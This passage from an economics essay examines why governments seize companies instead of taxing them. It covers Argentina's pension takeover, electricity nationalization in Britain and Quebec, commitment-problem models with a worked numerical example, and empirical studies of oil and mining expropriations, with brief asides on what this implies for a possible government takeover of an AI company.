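Argentina also took over its private pension funds for money in 2008, although there was little rent to take. Since 1994 workers had been able to save for retirement in individual accounts managed by private companies. In October President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over all 9.5 million accounts, which held about $30 billion. As PBS reported in *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008), she presented this as protection for retirees, whose investments had lost 40% of their value on average that year. Congress approved the plan a month later.

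The private system had serious faults, including high commissions and poor coverage. But Mesa-Lago (2009), in *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina*, points out that a 2007 law had already capped commissions and let workers move to the state system. About two million people moved. A government that wanted only to protect savers could have made moving easier for the rest.

The government needed cash. It had $11.7 billion in principal and $6.9 billion in interest due in 2009, according to Latin Finance (2008), and MercoPress (2008) reported that falling crop prices were squeezing its revenue. A leaked American embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, says Néstor Kirchner, the president's husband and predecessor, had a reputation for regularly asking for ideas to bring in money before the 2009 elections. This is secondhand evidence, but it fits the budget figures.

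The takeover relieved the budget in two ways. By Mesa-Lago's figures, it brought the state about $4.5 billion a year in workers' contributions. It also made the state its own creditor, because the funds had put 55% of their money into public securities. Argentina owed the pension funds about $3 billion of the $18.6 billion due in 2009. *Pension Privatization and Reversal of Pension Reforms in Argentina* (Bertranou, Cetrángolo and colleagues, 2018) credits the transfer with eliminating the state pension system's deficit and reducing government debt from 53% to 38% between 2009 and 2011. If those percentages are shares of national income, as they usually are, rapid economic growth must explain part of the fall.

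In return, the state had to pay the savers' pensions. This made the takeover more like a forced loan than the seizure of an oilfield, since the government received money immediately and took on decades of payments. The companies that managed the accounts lost their business. The law capped any compensation at the value of their share capital and let the state pay it in its own bonds.

Researchers disagree about how far debt explains the decision. Datz (2012), in *The Inextricable Link between Sovereign Debt and Pensions in Argentina, 1993–2010*, calls it the last stage of a long series of interventions driven by public debt. Malnight (2013), in *Coalitions, Institutions, and Nationalizations*, puts more weight on strong governing coalitions that were hostile to global markets. He compares Argentina and Hungary, which took over about $14 billion of private pensions in 2010, with Uruguay and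 Poland, which had similar systems and left them alone. But he judges whether a country was in crisis mainly by its growth and inflation, which are poor measures of debts falling due. Poland also stopped fitting his comparison in February 2014, when its pro-market government took just over half of the private funds' assets, mostly government bonds, and cancelled the bonds. A strong coalition may make such a takeover possible, but debt seems to better explain why governments wanted one.

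### Electricity in Britain and Quebec

Britain's Labour government nationalized electricity under a 1947 act that took effect in 1948. The country then had about 560 suppliers, which used different voltages and tariffs, and local councils owned nearly two-thirds of them. The government merged the suppliers into one national authority and a set of regional boards. Private shareholders received government-guaranteed stock worth roughly the market value of their shares. The councils received little more than relief from the debts on their power stations.

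The act required the new boards to extend supply to rural areas and make it cheaper. They had to cover their costs over a run of good and bad years, but the act did not require them to earn a profit for the Treasury. Judged by what a government does with the profits, the takeover was not meant to raise revenue.

Quebec's takeover of private power companies came closer to resource nationalism, because the province's rivers generate its power. In 1962 the premier, Jean Lesage, won an election on a plan to buy the main companies, under the slogan "masters in our own house". The provincial company, Hydro-Québec, bought eleven of them in 1963 for about C$604 million. Shareholders accepted its offers knowing that the province could expropriate the companies if they refused.

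The plan did have financial appeal for Quebec. Private power companies paid federal income tax, and a company owned by the province would not, so Quebec could keep money that would otherwise have gone to Ottawa and that no provincial tax would have captured. It used most of the gain to lower electricity rates and make them uniform, which helped remote regions that had been paying much more than Montreal.

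### Why cheap service usually won

Governments have usually taken over general-purpose services more to coordinate them and keep prices low than to raise revenue. Prussia is the main exception, and even its government had to promise cheap and uniform rates. This is probably because other businesses need railways and electricity to make their own products. A high price acts as a tax on all of them, and they are organized well enough to resist it. Tobacco doesn't have business customers who depend on it in this way. A frontier AI model is more like electricity in this respect, and proposals to run AI as a public utility also put cheap access ahead of revenue.

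A government that took over a company for other reasons can later use it to raise revenue. In the early 1980s the British Treasury set such strict financial limits for the electricity industry that prices had to rise, and critics called the increase a hidden tax. Hydro-Québec began paying regular dividends in the same decade, and for 2022 it paid the province about C$3.4 billion. Its customers in Québec still had some of the cheapest electricity in North America.

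## Why would a government seize a company it could tax?

After a state takes over an oil company, the company usually needs more workers to produce each barrel. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, measured oil output per worker in four countries relative to the American industry. Between the five years before an expropriation and the five years after it, this ratio fell by about 30% in Algeria, 34% in Venezuela, 53% in Peru and 60% in Colombia. Part of the fall occurred because American oil workers became about 30% more productive between 1976 and 1985. But in the paper's simulation of the Venezuelan industry, nationalization reduced profit by 65% over 1961 to 1980. Some of the damage began before the takeover, because companies that expected to lose their fields pumped faster and explored less.

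These losses make seizure puzzling. If private owners can earn 100 from an oilfield and the state can earn only 40, a 50% tax brings the treasury 50, which is more than it would get from owning the whole field. The economist Konstantin Sonin pointed out another advantage of taxing in his Moscow Times column *Rosneft Deal Is All About Taxes* (2012). When employees steal from a private company, its owners rather than taxpayers bear the loss and have to police the theft. A government that wanted only money would seem to have good reason to leave the owners in place and tax them.

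### The commitment problem

The usual explanation starts with the promises a state makes before a company invests. A state can promise to tax an oilfield at 50% for thirty years, but it also writes the laws and controls the police who would have to enforce that promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, show how serious it is with a deal that lasts a single period. The state would take everything at the end, so the company would never invest. A longer deal with a fixed final year has the same flaw. The state would seize the company in the final year, so it has no reason to keep its promise the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

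A deal can therefore last only if it has no known end and both sides always expect to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists call such a deal self-enforcing. The value of future investment restrains the state, but this restraint is weaker than it looks. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) reviews a long debate over whether investors would really stay away from a country that had seized property, since any one investor could profit by going back. Foreign mining companies, for example, did return to Chile.

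The company's bargaining position also weakens with time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign company has the most bargaining power before it invests, when it can still take its money and skills to another country. Once it has spent the money on wells, it cannot move them, and the state can threaten to take them. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the state also comes to need the company less, as local people learn the business and local competitors appear. If the project then proves far more profitable than anyone expected, the original terms look like a bad deal for the state, and it demands new ones. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It puts at risk both the company's rents and the quasi-rents that repay its drilling costs.

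Companies try to protect themselves by holding back some of their investment. Thomas and Worrall mention Imperial Oil's Cold Lake project in the Canadian tar sands, which the company cancelled in 1981 after oil prices fell and Ottawa introduced a new energy program. When Imperial resumed the project, it divided the investment into six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there", an executive explained. In Thomas and Worrall's mathematical model, the company should similarly start with a small investment and increase it over the years, while payments to the state also start low and grow. This way, the state can always expect to gain more in the future than it could by seizing the investment today.

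Oil companies seem to have adopted this strategy when they lost the stronger protection of military force. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) studied 7,450 oil and gas fields before and after the late 1960s, when the United States, Britain and France sharply reduced their use of force to protect companies abroad. Companies from those three countries then began to delay production by about three years on average in host countries with few limits on the head of government. Companies from other rich countries had already been producing later and did not change. Host governments' share of the rents rose by about 20 percentage points, which more than made up for the revenue they lost through the delays. Oil prices are unlikely to explain the change, because all the companies faced the same prices.

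### The model of Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin

A self-enforcing deal can still break down. The best-known account is *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which models a government and a foreign oil company that is better than the government at producing oil. The oil price changes from year to year. Each year, the company can pay the agreed tax or keep all of that year's revenue, and the government can leave the company alone or take it over. Whoever breaks the deal gains once but gives up the benefits of later cooperation.

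A tax that rises with the oil price may not prevent a seizure, even though everyone can observe the price, so neither side could lie about it, and the company would still profit from cutting its costs. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin explain why in an article for VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research. The government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the tax has to be one that both sides would choose to respect without an outside enforcer.

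That requirement sets both a lower and an upper limit on the tax. The government does better by seizing the company if the tax is too low, while the company does better by keeping the revenue and losing the field if it is too high. In most years some rate lies between these limits. But when the oil price is very high, the government may want more than the company would be willing to pay, so no rate satisfies both. The government then seizes the company, even though this wastes money, because its immediate gain exceeds everything it expects to lose later. The model therefore predicts more seizures when prices are very high and where little restrains the government from breaking its word. The history of oil nationalizations since 1960 fits both predictions.

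### A worked example

Suppose a company earns a rent of 100 a year, or 400 in a boom that lasts one year, and the state taxes that rent at 50%. If the state seizes the company, it gets all of this year's rent, but under state management the company earns only 40 in each later year. The government values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, money in two years at 0.81, and so on. An income that starts next year and continues forever is therefore worth nine times its yearly amount.

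In a normal year, the state collects 50 in tax and can expect 50 in each later year, which is worth 450, for a total of 500. If it seized the company, it would get 100 now and 40 in each later year, which is worth 360, for a total of 460, so taxing is slightly better. In a boom, taxing brings in 200 now and the same 450 later, for a total of 650, while seizing brings in 400 now and the same 360 later, for a total of 760.

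| Situation | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | Better for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, 50% tax | 50 + 450 = 500 | 100 + 360 = 460 | Taxing |
| Boom year, 50% tax | 200 + 450 = 650 | 400 + 360 = 760 | Seizing |
| Boom year, 80% tax for that year | 320 + 450 = 770 | 400 + 360 = 760 | Taxing |
| Normal year, 50% tax, next year's money counts 0.5 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 + 40 = 140 | Seizing |

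The boom makes seizing the company more profitable than taxing it, even though the state is no better at running it. The state still loses 90 in later years by seizing (450 less 360), but it now gains 200 immediately, compared with 50 in a normal year.

The last row describes a government that wants money soon, perhaps because it has debts to pay or expects to lose office. If it values money half as much for each year it has to wait, a permanent income starting next year is worth one year's payment. Seizing is then worth more than taxing even without a boom, 140 against 100. This government would prefer taxing only if the permanent tax rate were above 70%.

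### Opportunism and desperation

In *Direct Investment*, Cole and English distinguish two motives for seizing a company, opportunism and desperation. An opportunistic government acts in good times, when there is more to take, while a desperate one acts in bad times, when there is less to take but it badly needs the money. Of the two seizures in the table, Venezuela's takeover of the Orinoco projects in 2007 looks opportunistic, and Argentina's takeover of its pension funds in 2008 looks more like desperation.

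When a project's profits rise and fall with the rest of the economy, Tomz and Wright find that which of the two cases applies depends on how much less an extra dollar matters to leaders when they already have plenty. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, σ. The benefit of income c is c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), or the logarithm of c if σ is 1.

In the example, seizing the company doubles the state's income for the year, from 50 to 100 in a normal year and from 200 to 400 in a boom. If σ is 1, any doubling is equally valuable, so the government is equally tempted in both years. If σ is 2, the extra 50 in the normal year is worth four times as much to the government as the extra 200 in the boom, so it is most tempted when money is short. If σ is 0.5, the extra 200 is worth twice as much as the extra 50, so the government is more tempted in the boom. The table favors opportunism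 because it adds up money, which is equivalent to setting σ at zero.

A government desperate for money can often find it more easily by defaulting on its debts. In a recession, its interest payments stay the same, while the profits it could take by seizing a company shrink. In Tomz and Wright's simulations, all but the most risk-tolerant governments are therefore more likely to default than to expropriate. In their data for much of the twentieth century, defaults and expropriations came in alternating waves, which would be odd if desperation caused most of both. Argentina combined the two by seizing pension funds that held a large amount of its debt.

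### Taxes that rise with the rent

If the state in the example takes 80% of the rent in the boom year, it collects 320 immediately. Taxing is then worth 770, slightly more than the 760 from seizing, and the owners keep 80 and their company. A resource rent tax, which applies only to profit above a normal return, automatically takes a larger share of total profit in a boom. If the company's investors need a normal return of 50 on top of the rent, a 50% rent tax takes a third of the total profit of 150 in a normal year and 44% of the 450 in the boom. That is still too little to prevent the seizure, so the tax rate must also rise in booms or be higher all the time. A permanent rate of 60% would be enough, making taxing worth 780 in the boom, and Norway's 78% would leave a wide margin.

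Low taxes, by contrast, can make a company more likely to be seized. If the tax were 40%, it would bring in only 400 in a normal year, and the state would gain by seizing the company even without a boom. Paltseva and colleagues, who studied oilfields, similarly conclude that in countries with weak institutions, a tax cut on its own may discourage investment because it raises the risk of expropriation.

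Even a well-designed tax fails to prevent seizure if the boom is large enough. Suppose the rent reaches 600. Seizing is now worth 960, so the state prefers taxing only if it can collect at least 510 this year. But the company's own future is worth only 450 (50 a year after tax, nine times over), so it would keep the money and abandon the field rather than pay. Changing the normal tax rate does not help, because whatever it adds to the state's future income it takes from the company's. In this example, no tax can prevent a seizure once the rent passes 540, the value of the extra 60 a year that private managers would earn in later years. This is the core of the model by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in which the state's poor management gives the company some protection, but a large enough boom outweighs it.

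Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, object that oil companies do not typically refuse to pay what they owe. They prefer an explanation based on insurance. Many governments depend on oil for their budgets and want an income that does not swing with the price. In the example, the company could offer the state a flat 60 every year, which is worth 600 to the state at any time, more than the 460 from seizing in a normal year. In the boom, though, the company would keep 340 of the 400, and seizing would be worth 760. Steadier payments therefore make seizing more tempting when prices are high.

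A company can only guess what a seizure would cost the government, so it can't know exactly how much to offer in each boom to prevent one. Stroebel and van Benthem show that the best contract may accept some risk of seizure, because one generous enough to satisfy every possible government would provide little insurance. They also find that real contracts are cruder than the best ones. In 2,468 agreements from 38 countries, the state's revenue rose by a nearly constant amount for each extra dollar on the oil price, whether the price was low or high. Very few agreements came close to the 80% boom rate.

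A government can introduce such a rate later, but doing so brings back the commitment problem. Britain changed its basic North Sea tax rate several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45% to 75%, according to Thomas and Worrall. *Finders, Keepers?* (Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem, 2016) describes the resulting cycle, in which a low tax attracts investment, the investment tempts the government to raise the tax, companies then invest less, and the government has to lower the tax again. A boom rate prevents seizure without causing this cycle only if investors know about it before they invest and believe it will fall when the boom ends.

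### What full compensation changes

So far the state has paid the owners nothing. With the tax at 50%, the owners could expect to keep 200 in the boom year and 50 a year afterwards, worth 650 in total. If the state has to pay them that amount, its gain from seizing the company falls from 760 to 110. Taxing is still worth 650, so the state would be 540 worse off seizing the company than taxing it.

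The tax rate does not affect this loss. A higher tax reduces the compensation the state owes the owners, but it increases the tax revenue the state gives up by the same amount. Full compensation prevents the state from gaining at the owners' expense, so the loss comes entirely from running the company less profitably than they did. If the state could earn 100 a year, as they did, it would break even.

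A government that seizes a company for revenue must therefore either underpay the owners or earn more from the company than they could. In the example, a company that the state runs badly is worth seizing only if the owners receive less than 110, or about 17% of what they lose. Prussia earned more than private owners could by buying railways with money borrowed at lower interest rates than private investors could get. Quebec did so partly by avoiding federal tax on its power companies.

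Compensation can seem fair and still fall far short of this standard. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela based compensation for their oil companies on book value, so they paid roughly what the equipment was worth and got most of the rent for nothing. The market price can also be too low, since investors who expect a seizure will already have marked the shares down.

### Hidden profits, patronage and anger

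The example assumes that the state can see the rent and collect its half, but often it cannot. A company can buy equipment from its own foreign affiliate at an inflated price, or sell its oil to one below the market price, so that the profit appears in a country with lower taxes. If it hides 40 of its 100, the 50% tax brings in only 30 a year. Taxing is then worth 300 and seizing 460, so the state has a reason to take over the company in a normal year. This also answers part of Stroebel and van Benthem's objection, because a company can limit how much a tax raises without openly refusing to pay.

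In The Moscow Times, Sonin, who helped write the original model, puts even more weight on weak tax collection. He argues that governments have nationalized companies mainly to make them easier to tax, and that this explains why most oil nationalizations have taken place in developing countries. In his view, Britain and the United States could get the money through their tax offices. But a government too weak to audit a private company may also struggle to control a state-owned one, whose managers can hide profits too. Sonin expected the Russian state company Rosneft to bring the budget a great deal of money but face almost no control over its investment and efficiency.

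Domestic owners hide income as well. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models a country where foreign companies and a local elite divide the rent. A government elected by the poorer majority can tax only the part of the elite's income that it can see. Whichever group rules receives nearly all the visible gain from keeping more rent at home, so both democrats and autocrats have a reason to demand more from the foreign company.

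The people who decide on a takeover may also gain from it in ways that never reach the treasury. A minister can give a state company's jobs to supporters and its contracts to friends, which is much harder with a company that only pays tax. Sonin considers politicians' desire for wealth and power too obvious a motive to discuss. Çakır Melek shows that the number of oil workers in Algeria had been falling before nationalization and then rose quickly, faster than output. Some of the new workers replaced departing foreign engineers, but politicians handing out jobs would also produce this pattern. A leader who values the jobs may value the inefficient company that earns 40 at more than 40.

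Anger at an unfair split can have the same effect, even when nobody profits from it. In a normal year, the state in the example prefers taxing by a margin of only 40, so a modest political reward for standing up to the company would make it prefer seizure. Tomz and Wright count nationalist feeling among the direct benefits of expropriation, especially in natural resources. Nationalist feeling can also make ownership matter for its own sake. Bolivia's vice president, Álvaro García Linera, said in 2007 that foreign companies were welcome to work in the country for a profit but would never own its oil and gas again, a demand that a higher tax would not have met.

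Some citizens may care more about how income is shared than about how much there is. Roberto Chang, an economist at Rutgers University, and his coauthors treat the choice between private and national ownership of resources as a trade-off between efficiency and equality, because national ownership spreads income more widely but weakens the incentive to work hard. A government that put equality first could rationally accept the fall from 100 to 40 if it had no other way to get the money to poorer households. A government with a working tax and welfare system would have to explain why it did not use that instead.

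### Did investment treaties end the obsolescing bargain?

Many scholars of international business think Vernon's idea is out of date. Eden and colleagues, who want to revise the idea rather than abandon it, summarize the case against it. Governments now compete for foreign investment, and few bargain with companies over whether to let them in. Studies of manufacturing, especially in high technology, found that companies often kept their bargaining power, because they could move factories more easily than mines and kept bringing in new technology that the host country wanted. In the Mexican car industry, the government was strongest before the foreign companies arrived, and the companies grew stronger once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. But Thomas and Worrall's model predicts that the host state's share will tend to grow in manufacturing too, unless forces like these are strong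 enough to stop it.

Treaties seem to deal with the commitment problem more directly. Under a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, usually by letting them take disputes to international arbitration. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal treat such treaties as a way for a state to bind itself. If the state breaks the treaty, investors who win an arbitration award can try to seize some of its property abroad. A treaty can deter seizure without securing full compensation. In the boom year of the example, it only has to make the state expect to pay more than 110. But if the rent rises to 600, taxing at 50% is worth 750 and seizing is worth 960, so the expected payment has to exceed 210, and a treaty that was enough in the smaller boom may no longer deter seizure.

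In VoxEU's *Oil price risk, expropriation and bilateral investment treaties*, Stroebel and van Benthem find signs that treaties help, though the effect is small. If treaties make a government's promises more believable, companies should be willing to give it a steadier income, since they have less reason to fear a seizure when prices rise. They find that a country with 30 more treaties than another gets about two cents less from each extra dollar on the oil price.

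The timing of seizures is harder to reconcile with the claim that treaties ended them. Oil nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s, before states signed most of their investment treaties in the 1990s. Nationalizations resumed when prices rose in the 2000s, even though there were more treaties than ever. In 1990, Thomas and Worrall suggested that a glut of raw materials was one reason for the lull. Arbitration is also slow, as ConocoPhillips found in Venezuela, and its rulings are hard to enforce, as Orano found in Niger.

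Outside penalties can even lead to more seizures once they have been imposed. In 1962, after a Brazilian takeover of an American-owned telephone company, the United States Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to any government that expropriated American property and did not settle within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall, the United States used it only once, in 1963, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which had nationalized the local distribution businesses of three American oil companies. With its aid already cut off, Ceylon had nothing more to fear from the amendment and nationalized nearly all the remaining oil distributors.

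Investment treaties protect foreigners, so they would not protect the American shareholders of an American AI company if Washington seized it. Those shareholders would have to rely on American compensation law and on their votes. Their votes may matter a good deal. The models described here assume foreign owners, whose losses do the government no harm at home. Tomz and Wright cite an argument that governments hesitate to default on bonds once their own citizens have bought them, because defaulting would hurt their constituents. Governments should be similarly reluctant to seize shares that their citizens own, particularly through pension funds. They would be less reluctant if most of the shares belonged to a few very rich people whom other voters resented.

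## Under what conditions have governments seized oil companies and mines?

Between 1967 and 1974, Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia took over all or part of their foreign-owned copper mines. Jamaica, Guinea, Guyana and other countries that exported bauxite, the ore of aluminium, went through a similar wave in 1974 and 1975, after which the takeovers stopped. These countries had little in common politically, so a shared cause, such as the price of their exports, seems likelier than separate domestic crises. Several researchers have compiled lists of takeovers that can be used to test this explanation, along with the prediction by Guriev and colleagues that governments seize companies when prices are very high and little restrains the head of government.

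### Price booms

Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, searched US Bureau of Mines yearbooks for expropriations in seven minerals (bauxite, copper, lead, nickel, silver, tin and zinc) from 1960 to 2002. For each mineral, he followed the eight non-communist developing countries that exported the most of it. Each observation is one mineral in one country in one year, for a total of 2,408 (8 × 7 × 43).

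He found 50 expropriations in the broad sense economists use. In 20 of them the government seized assets, in 12 it demanded more shares than the contract gave it, and in 18 it imposed new taxes or similar costs on the mining companies. Only the first two groups, 32 cases in total, were seizures in the narrower sense.

Duncan called a year a boom if the mineral's price, adjusted for inflation, was at least 50% above its long-run average. The chance of an expropriation was 10.1% in a boom year and 1.5% in other years. Booms made up 7% of the observations but contained 34% of the expropriations. Governments expropriated less when prices were unusually low than at other times, which supports opportunism over desperation as the explanation.

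The 2,408 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all eight exporters of a mineral face the same world price. The data contain only 301 combinations of mineral and year, about 21 of which were booms. For bauxite, the chance of expropriation in a boom was 50%, but that figure appears to come from a single year in which four of the eight exporters carried out expropriations. There were no expropriations during the booms in lead and zinc.

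Prices also don't explain why expropriations nearly stopped after the 1970s. Of the 50 expropriations, 49 took place before 1980. The average price of the seven minerals was slightly higher in the 1980s than in the 1960s, yet expropriations fell from 12 to one. The one in the 1980s came when the Dominican Republic acted against a nickel project after the price had almost tripled in a year. Duncan concludes that governments had become less likely to expropriate at any given price. One reason may be that many had switched to contracts that gave them a share of the profits. They also had less left to take, since mines in which governments held shares produced 43% of the world's copper exports in 1970, up from 2.5% in 1960.

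In a business research group's 1970s survey of 233 American companies, executives most often blamed expropriation on radical political change. Duncan finds little sign of this in mining. Expropriations were no more common in years when a country changed its constitution or its head of government, and economic growth and the balance of payments did not predict them. Countries that had become independent within the previous five years expropriated more, but most of this effect disappears once he controls for the decade and how democratic the country was.

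In a VoxEU article, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin count 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil companies from 1960 to 2002. They find that nationalization was more likely when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when political institutions were weak. Both results hold when they compare each country only with itself at other times.

These 73 nationalizations were not all separate decisions, however. *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (Wilson and Wright 2015) lists the 61 cases under autocratic governments from a later version of the same data, which runs to 2006. Of these, 52 happened in the 1970s. Ecuador appears six times, and Saudi Arabia's gradual purchase of Aramco accounts for four entries. The link with prices therefore depends heavily on one decade, when much else about the oil industry was also changing.

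### How seizures spread

Another factor was that governments were watching each other. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry*, followed 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 to see when each founded a majority state-owned oil company. Once a country had done so, he dropped it from the data unless it later privatized the company. His statistical method combines the historical record with prior estimates. Some of these estimates came from oil consultants in Dubai, who put a country's chance of nationalizing in a given year at about 0.5%.

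Mahdavi found that countries were more likely to nationalize if others had done so the year before. The effect was strongest within a region and faded over a few years. He thinks this is mainly because governments fear punishment less as more countries nationalize. The embargo that hurt Iran after 1951 would have been much harder to organize in the early 1970s, when its neighbors were nationalizing too. Governments also copied one another. In the late 1930s, the energy commission of Brazil's dictator, Getúlio Vargas, cited the state oil companies of Argentina and Bolivia as examples to follow.

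This spread is hard to distinguish from the effect of prices, because a price rise tempts every producer at once. When Mahdavi adds the number of recent nationalizations in a country's region to his model, the estimated effect of the oil price falls by about two thirds, so some of the apparent response to high prices may have been a response to the neighbors. But oil producers in one region also shared things that his model leaves out, including the same few foreign companies and, in the Middle East, the same wars.

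OPEC membership also raised the yearly chance of nationalization, from about 1% to just under 5%. Mahdavi uses membership as a stand-in for the belief that foreign companies were taking too much, since he had no figures on how most countries divided their oil income. This stand-in is crude because OPEC also helped its members bargain together, which could have led to nationalization regardless of what people thought was fair.

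Mahdavi's later work, *Why Nationalize* (2020), puts more weight on information and on how secure leaders feel. He returns to Iran and Saudi Arabia, which both learned that other oil states were getting better terms. The Saudi regime was strong and left its oil in private hands in 1949, while the weaker Iranian regime nationalized in 1951. This fits the theory that leaders who may soon lose power care less about future oil income. The theory is hard to test because a leader's fear of losing power is harder to observe than the loss itself. Duncan found that changes of government do not predict expropriation, but this does not refute the theory, since a leader who fears losing power may seize a mine, use the money to win support and stay in office.

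### Are democracies more likely to expropriate?

The studies contradict each other about democracy. They all use Polity, a dataset that scores each country's political institutions every year from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Duncan finds that democracies expropriated more, particularly in booms. The table shows his model's estimates of the yearly chance of expropriation for one mineral in one country that has not recently become independent.

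| Period and price | Full autocracy (−10) | Middle of the scale (0) | Full democracy (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s, no boom | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| 1960s and 1970s, boom | 6.1% | 22.1% | 50.4% |
| 1980 to 2002, no boom | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1980 to 2002, boom | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

His explanation is that parties in a democracy expect to lose power sooner or later, so they give less weight to the future income the country would lose by a seizure. A party may also seize a mine now because it thinks its rivals will otherwise do so.

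In Mahdavi's model, the yearly chance of nationalization falls from 3% in a full autocracy to less than 1% in a full democracy. Guriev and colleagues also find fewer nationalizations in more democratic countries and in countries with strong executive constraints, meaning legal and political limits on what a head of government can do alone.

Duncan's wide definition of expropriation probably doesn't explain why his results differ from the oil data. Counting taxes would make democracies look worse if elected governments tend to tax mining companies and dictators tend to seize them. But he also analyzed seizures, share demands and taxes separately, and the results were much the same. With 20 cases or fewer in each group, he could have missed a moderate difference, though probably not a complete reversal. Forced share sales can't be the cause either, because the oil data also include them, as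 the four Saudi entries show.

The choice of countries is a more likely explanation. Duncan's sample consists of leading mineral exporters, including Jamaica, a well-established parliamentary democracy, and Chile, which was also a democracy when it took its copper mines. Bauxite accounted for 16 of his 50 cases, so a few elected governments around the Caribbean could have strongly influenced the result. In oil, many of the governments that nationalized more than once were Gulf monarchies. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates make up 13 of the 61 cases in autocracies.

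Duncan's result on democracy comes from comparing different countries, so it could reflect anything else that the democracies in his sample had in common, such as rich deposits or bad contracts. Guriev and colleagues compare each country with itself over time and find that nationalization became more likely when its institutions weakened. That is more convincing, but it does not establish that weaker institutions caused nationalization. A new ruling party may close the parliament and seize the oilfields, both to secure its power.

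Even in the oil data, the result for democracy depends on which dataset is used. In Mahdavi's own data, the democracy score mattered and the age of the regime did not. When he applied the same model to the nationalizations that Guriev and colleagues had collected, the democracy score no longer had a clear effect, but countries with older regimes nationalized less.

The evidence on executive constraints is somewhat better, but much of it comes from comparing dictatorships. Wilson and Wright find that in autocracies run by a party or the military, each extra point on a seven-point scale of constraints lowered the yearly chance of an oil nationalization by 1.2 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance across all autocracies was about 2%. In autocracies ruled by one person, including monarchies, constraints had no clear effect, and having a legislature was associated with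 more nationalization after controlling for other differences. Legislatures probably do little to restrain rulers who control them.

Oil companies also seem to believe that constraints matter. In a separate article for VoxEU, Stroebel and van Benthem report that governments under tighter constraints tend to have contracts that give them steadier income. When constraints are tighter by a typical difference between countries, the government's revenue rises by about five cents less for each extra dollar on the oil price. They found the same pattern, with a smaller effect, for investment treaties.

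Elections and constraints on the executive may have opposite effects on expropriation. Voters can reward a government for taking money from an unpopular company, while courts and legislatures can stop or slow the government. Polity's democracy score combines elections and constraints, so a higher score could predict more expropriation in one group of countries and less in another.

### Rich countries

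Most of these studies leave out rich countries, but Duncan also looked at Australia and Canada, which export large amounts of the same minerals. He found 11 expropriations there between 1960 and 1996, four of them by state or provincial governments. The yearly chance of expropriation was 9.3% during a boom and 1.33% otherwise, nearly the same as in the developing countries.

These figures imply that only about four of the 11 happened in booms, so the similarity may be partly luck. The study also does not divide the 11 into seizures and taxes, and the one case it describes is a rise in provincial taxes on Canadian copper. The figures do suggest that even a rich democracy with strong courts may demand a larger share when prices are high. They also cast doubt on Duncan's own result about democracy. Australia and Canada were full democracies, so if democracy had the effect shown in the table,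 they should have expropriated much more often in booms than the average developing country, at least before 1980.

The United States never nationalized its oil, though Mahdavi's data include it as a country that could have. His model estimates that its chance of doing so peaked at about 10% in 1974, after the largest one-year rise in the oil price in the sample. The estimated chance rose that year in all 29 countries that had not yet nationalized, reaching 34% in Gabon and 62% in Qatar. The US government controlled oil prices and later taxed the windfall instead of taking over the companies. An event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this outcome doesn't show that the model was wrong, but Mahdavi counts the United States among its weak predictions.

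The 10% is the chance of founding a majority state-owned oil company, not of a seizure, and a government can found a company without seizing anything. Canada counts as having nationalized its oil in 1975 because it founded Petro-Canada, a state company that grew largely by buying businesses from willing sellers. Norway's founding of Statoil would count by the same rule. If rich democracies that want a part in the oil business tend to found or buy companies rather than seize them, the model overstates how likely a seizure was in the United States.

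### Which industries governments take

Oil and mining companies are the usual targets, but governments have seized companies in many other industries too. Hajzler, in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, compiles records of 625 acts of expropriation against foreign investors from 1960 to 2006. An act means a government forced foreign owners to give up one or more companies in the same industry in the same year. Developing countries committed 423 of these acts in the 1970s, 17 in the 1980s, 22 in the 1990s and 27 from 2000 to 2006.

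Petroleum and mining accounted for 32% of expropriation acts in the 1970s and 37% from 2000 to 2006. In the 16 countries for which Hajzler has comparable recent figures, they produced only 6% or 7% of output, so governments took oil companies and mines much more often than the industries' size would suggest. But these acts took foreign-owned property, so the industries' share of foreign investment is a better comparison than their share of output. Petroleum and mining made up 40% of American companies' investments in the countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 14% in the countries that had not. Relative to what foreigners owned, governments may have had no special preference for oil and mines.

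Foreign companies put a lot of money into oil and mines in the riskiest countries. Hajzler suggests that governments with bad reputations attract them by selling mineral rights cheaply. In the 1990s, for example, Venezuela cut the royalty on many oil contracts to 1%. Such terms compensate investors for the risk, but they can also lead to another seizure. Bolivia took foreign oil companies' assets in the 1930s, 1969 and 2006.

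Manufacturing accounted for 27% of the acts in the 1970s and banking and insurance for another 12%, so governments also seized companies that had no mineral deposits. Utilities and communications are probably the categories closest to AI. Together they made up 7% of the acts in the 1970s and about 19% from 2000 to 2006, but the later figure represents only five acts, and the data do not show why governments took the companies.

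### The United States and AI

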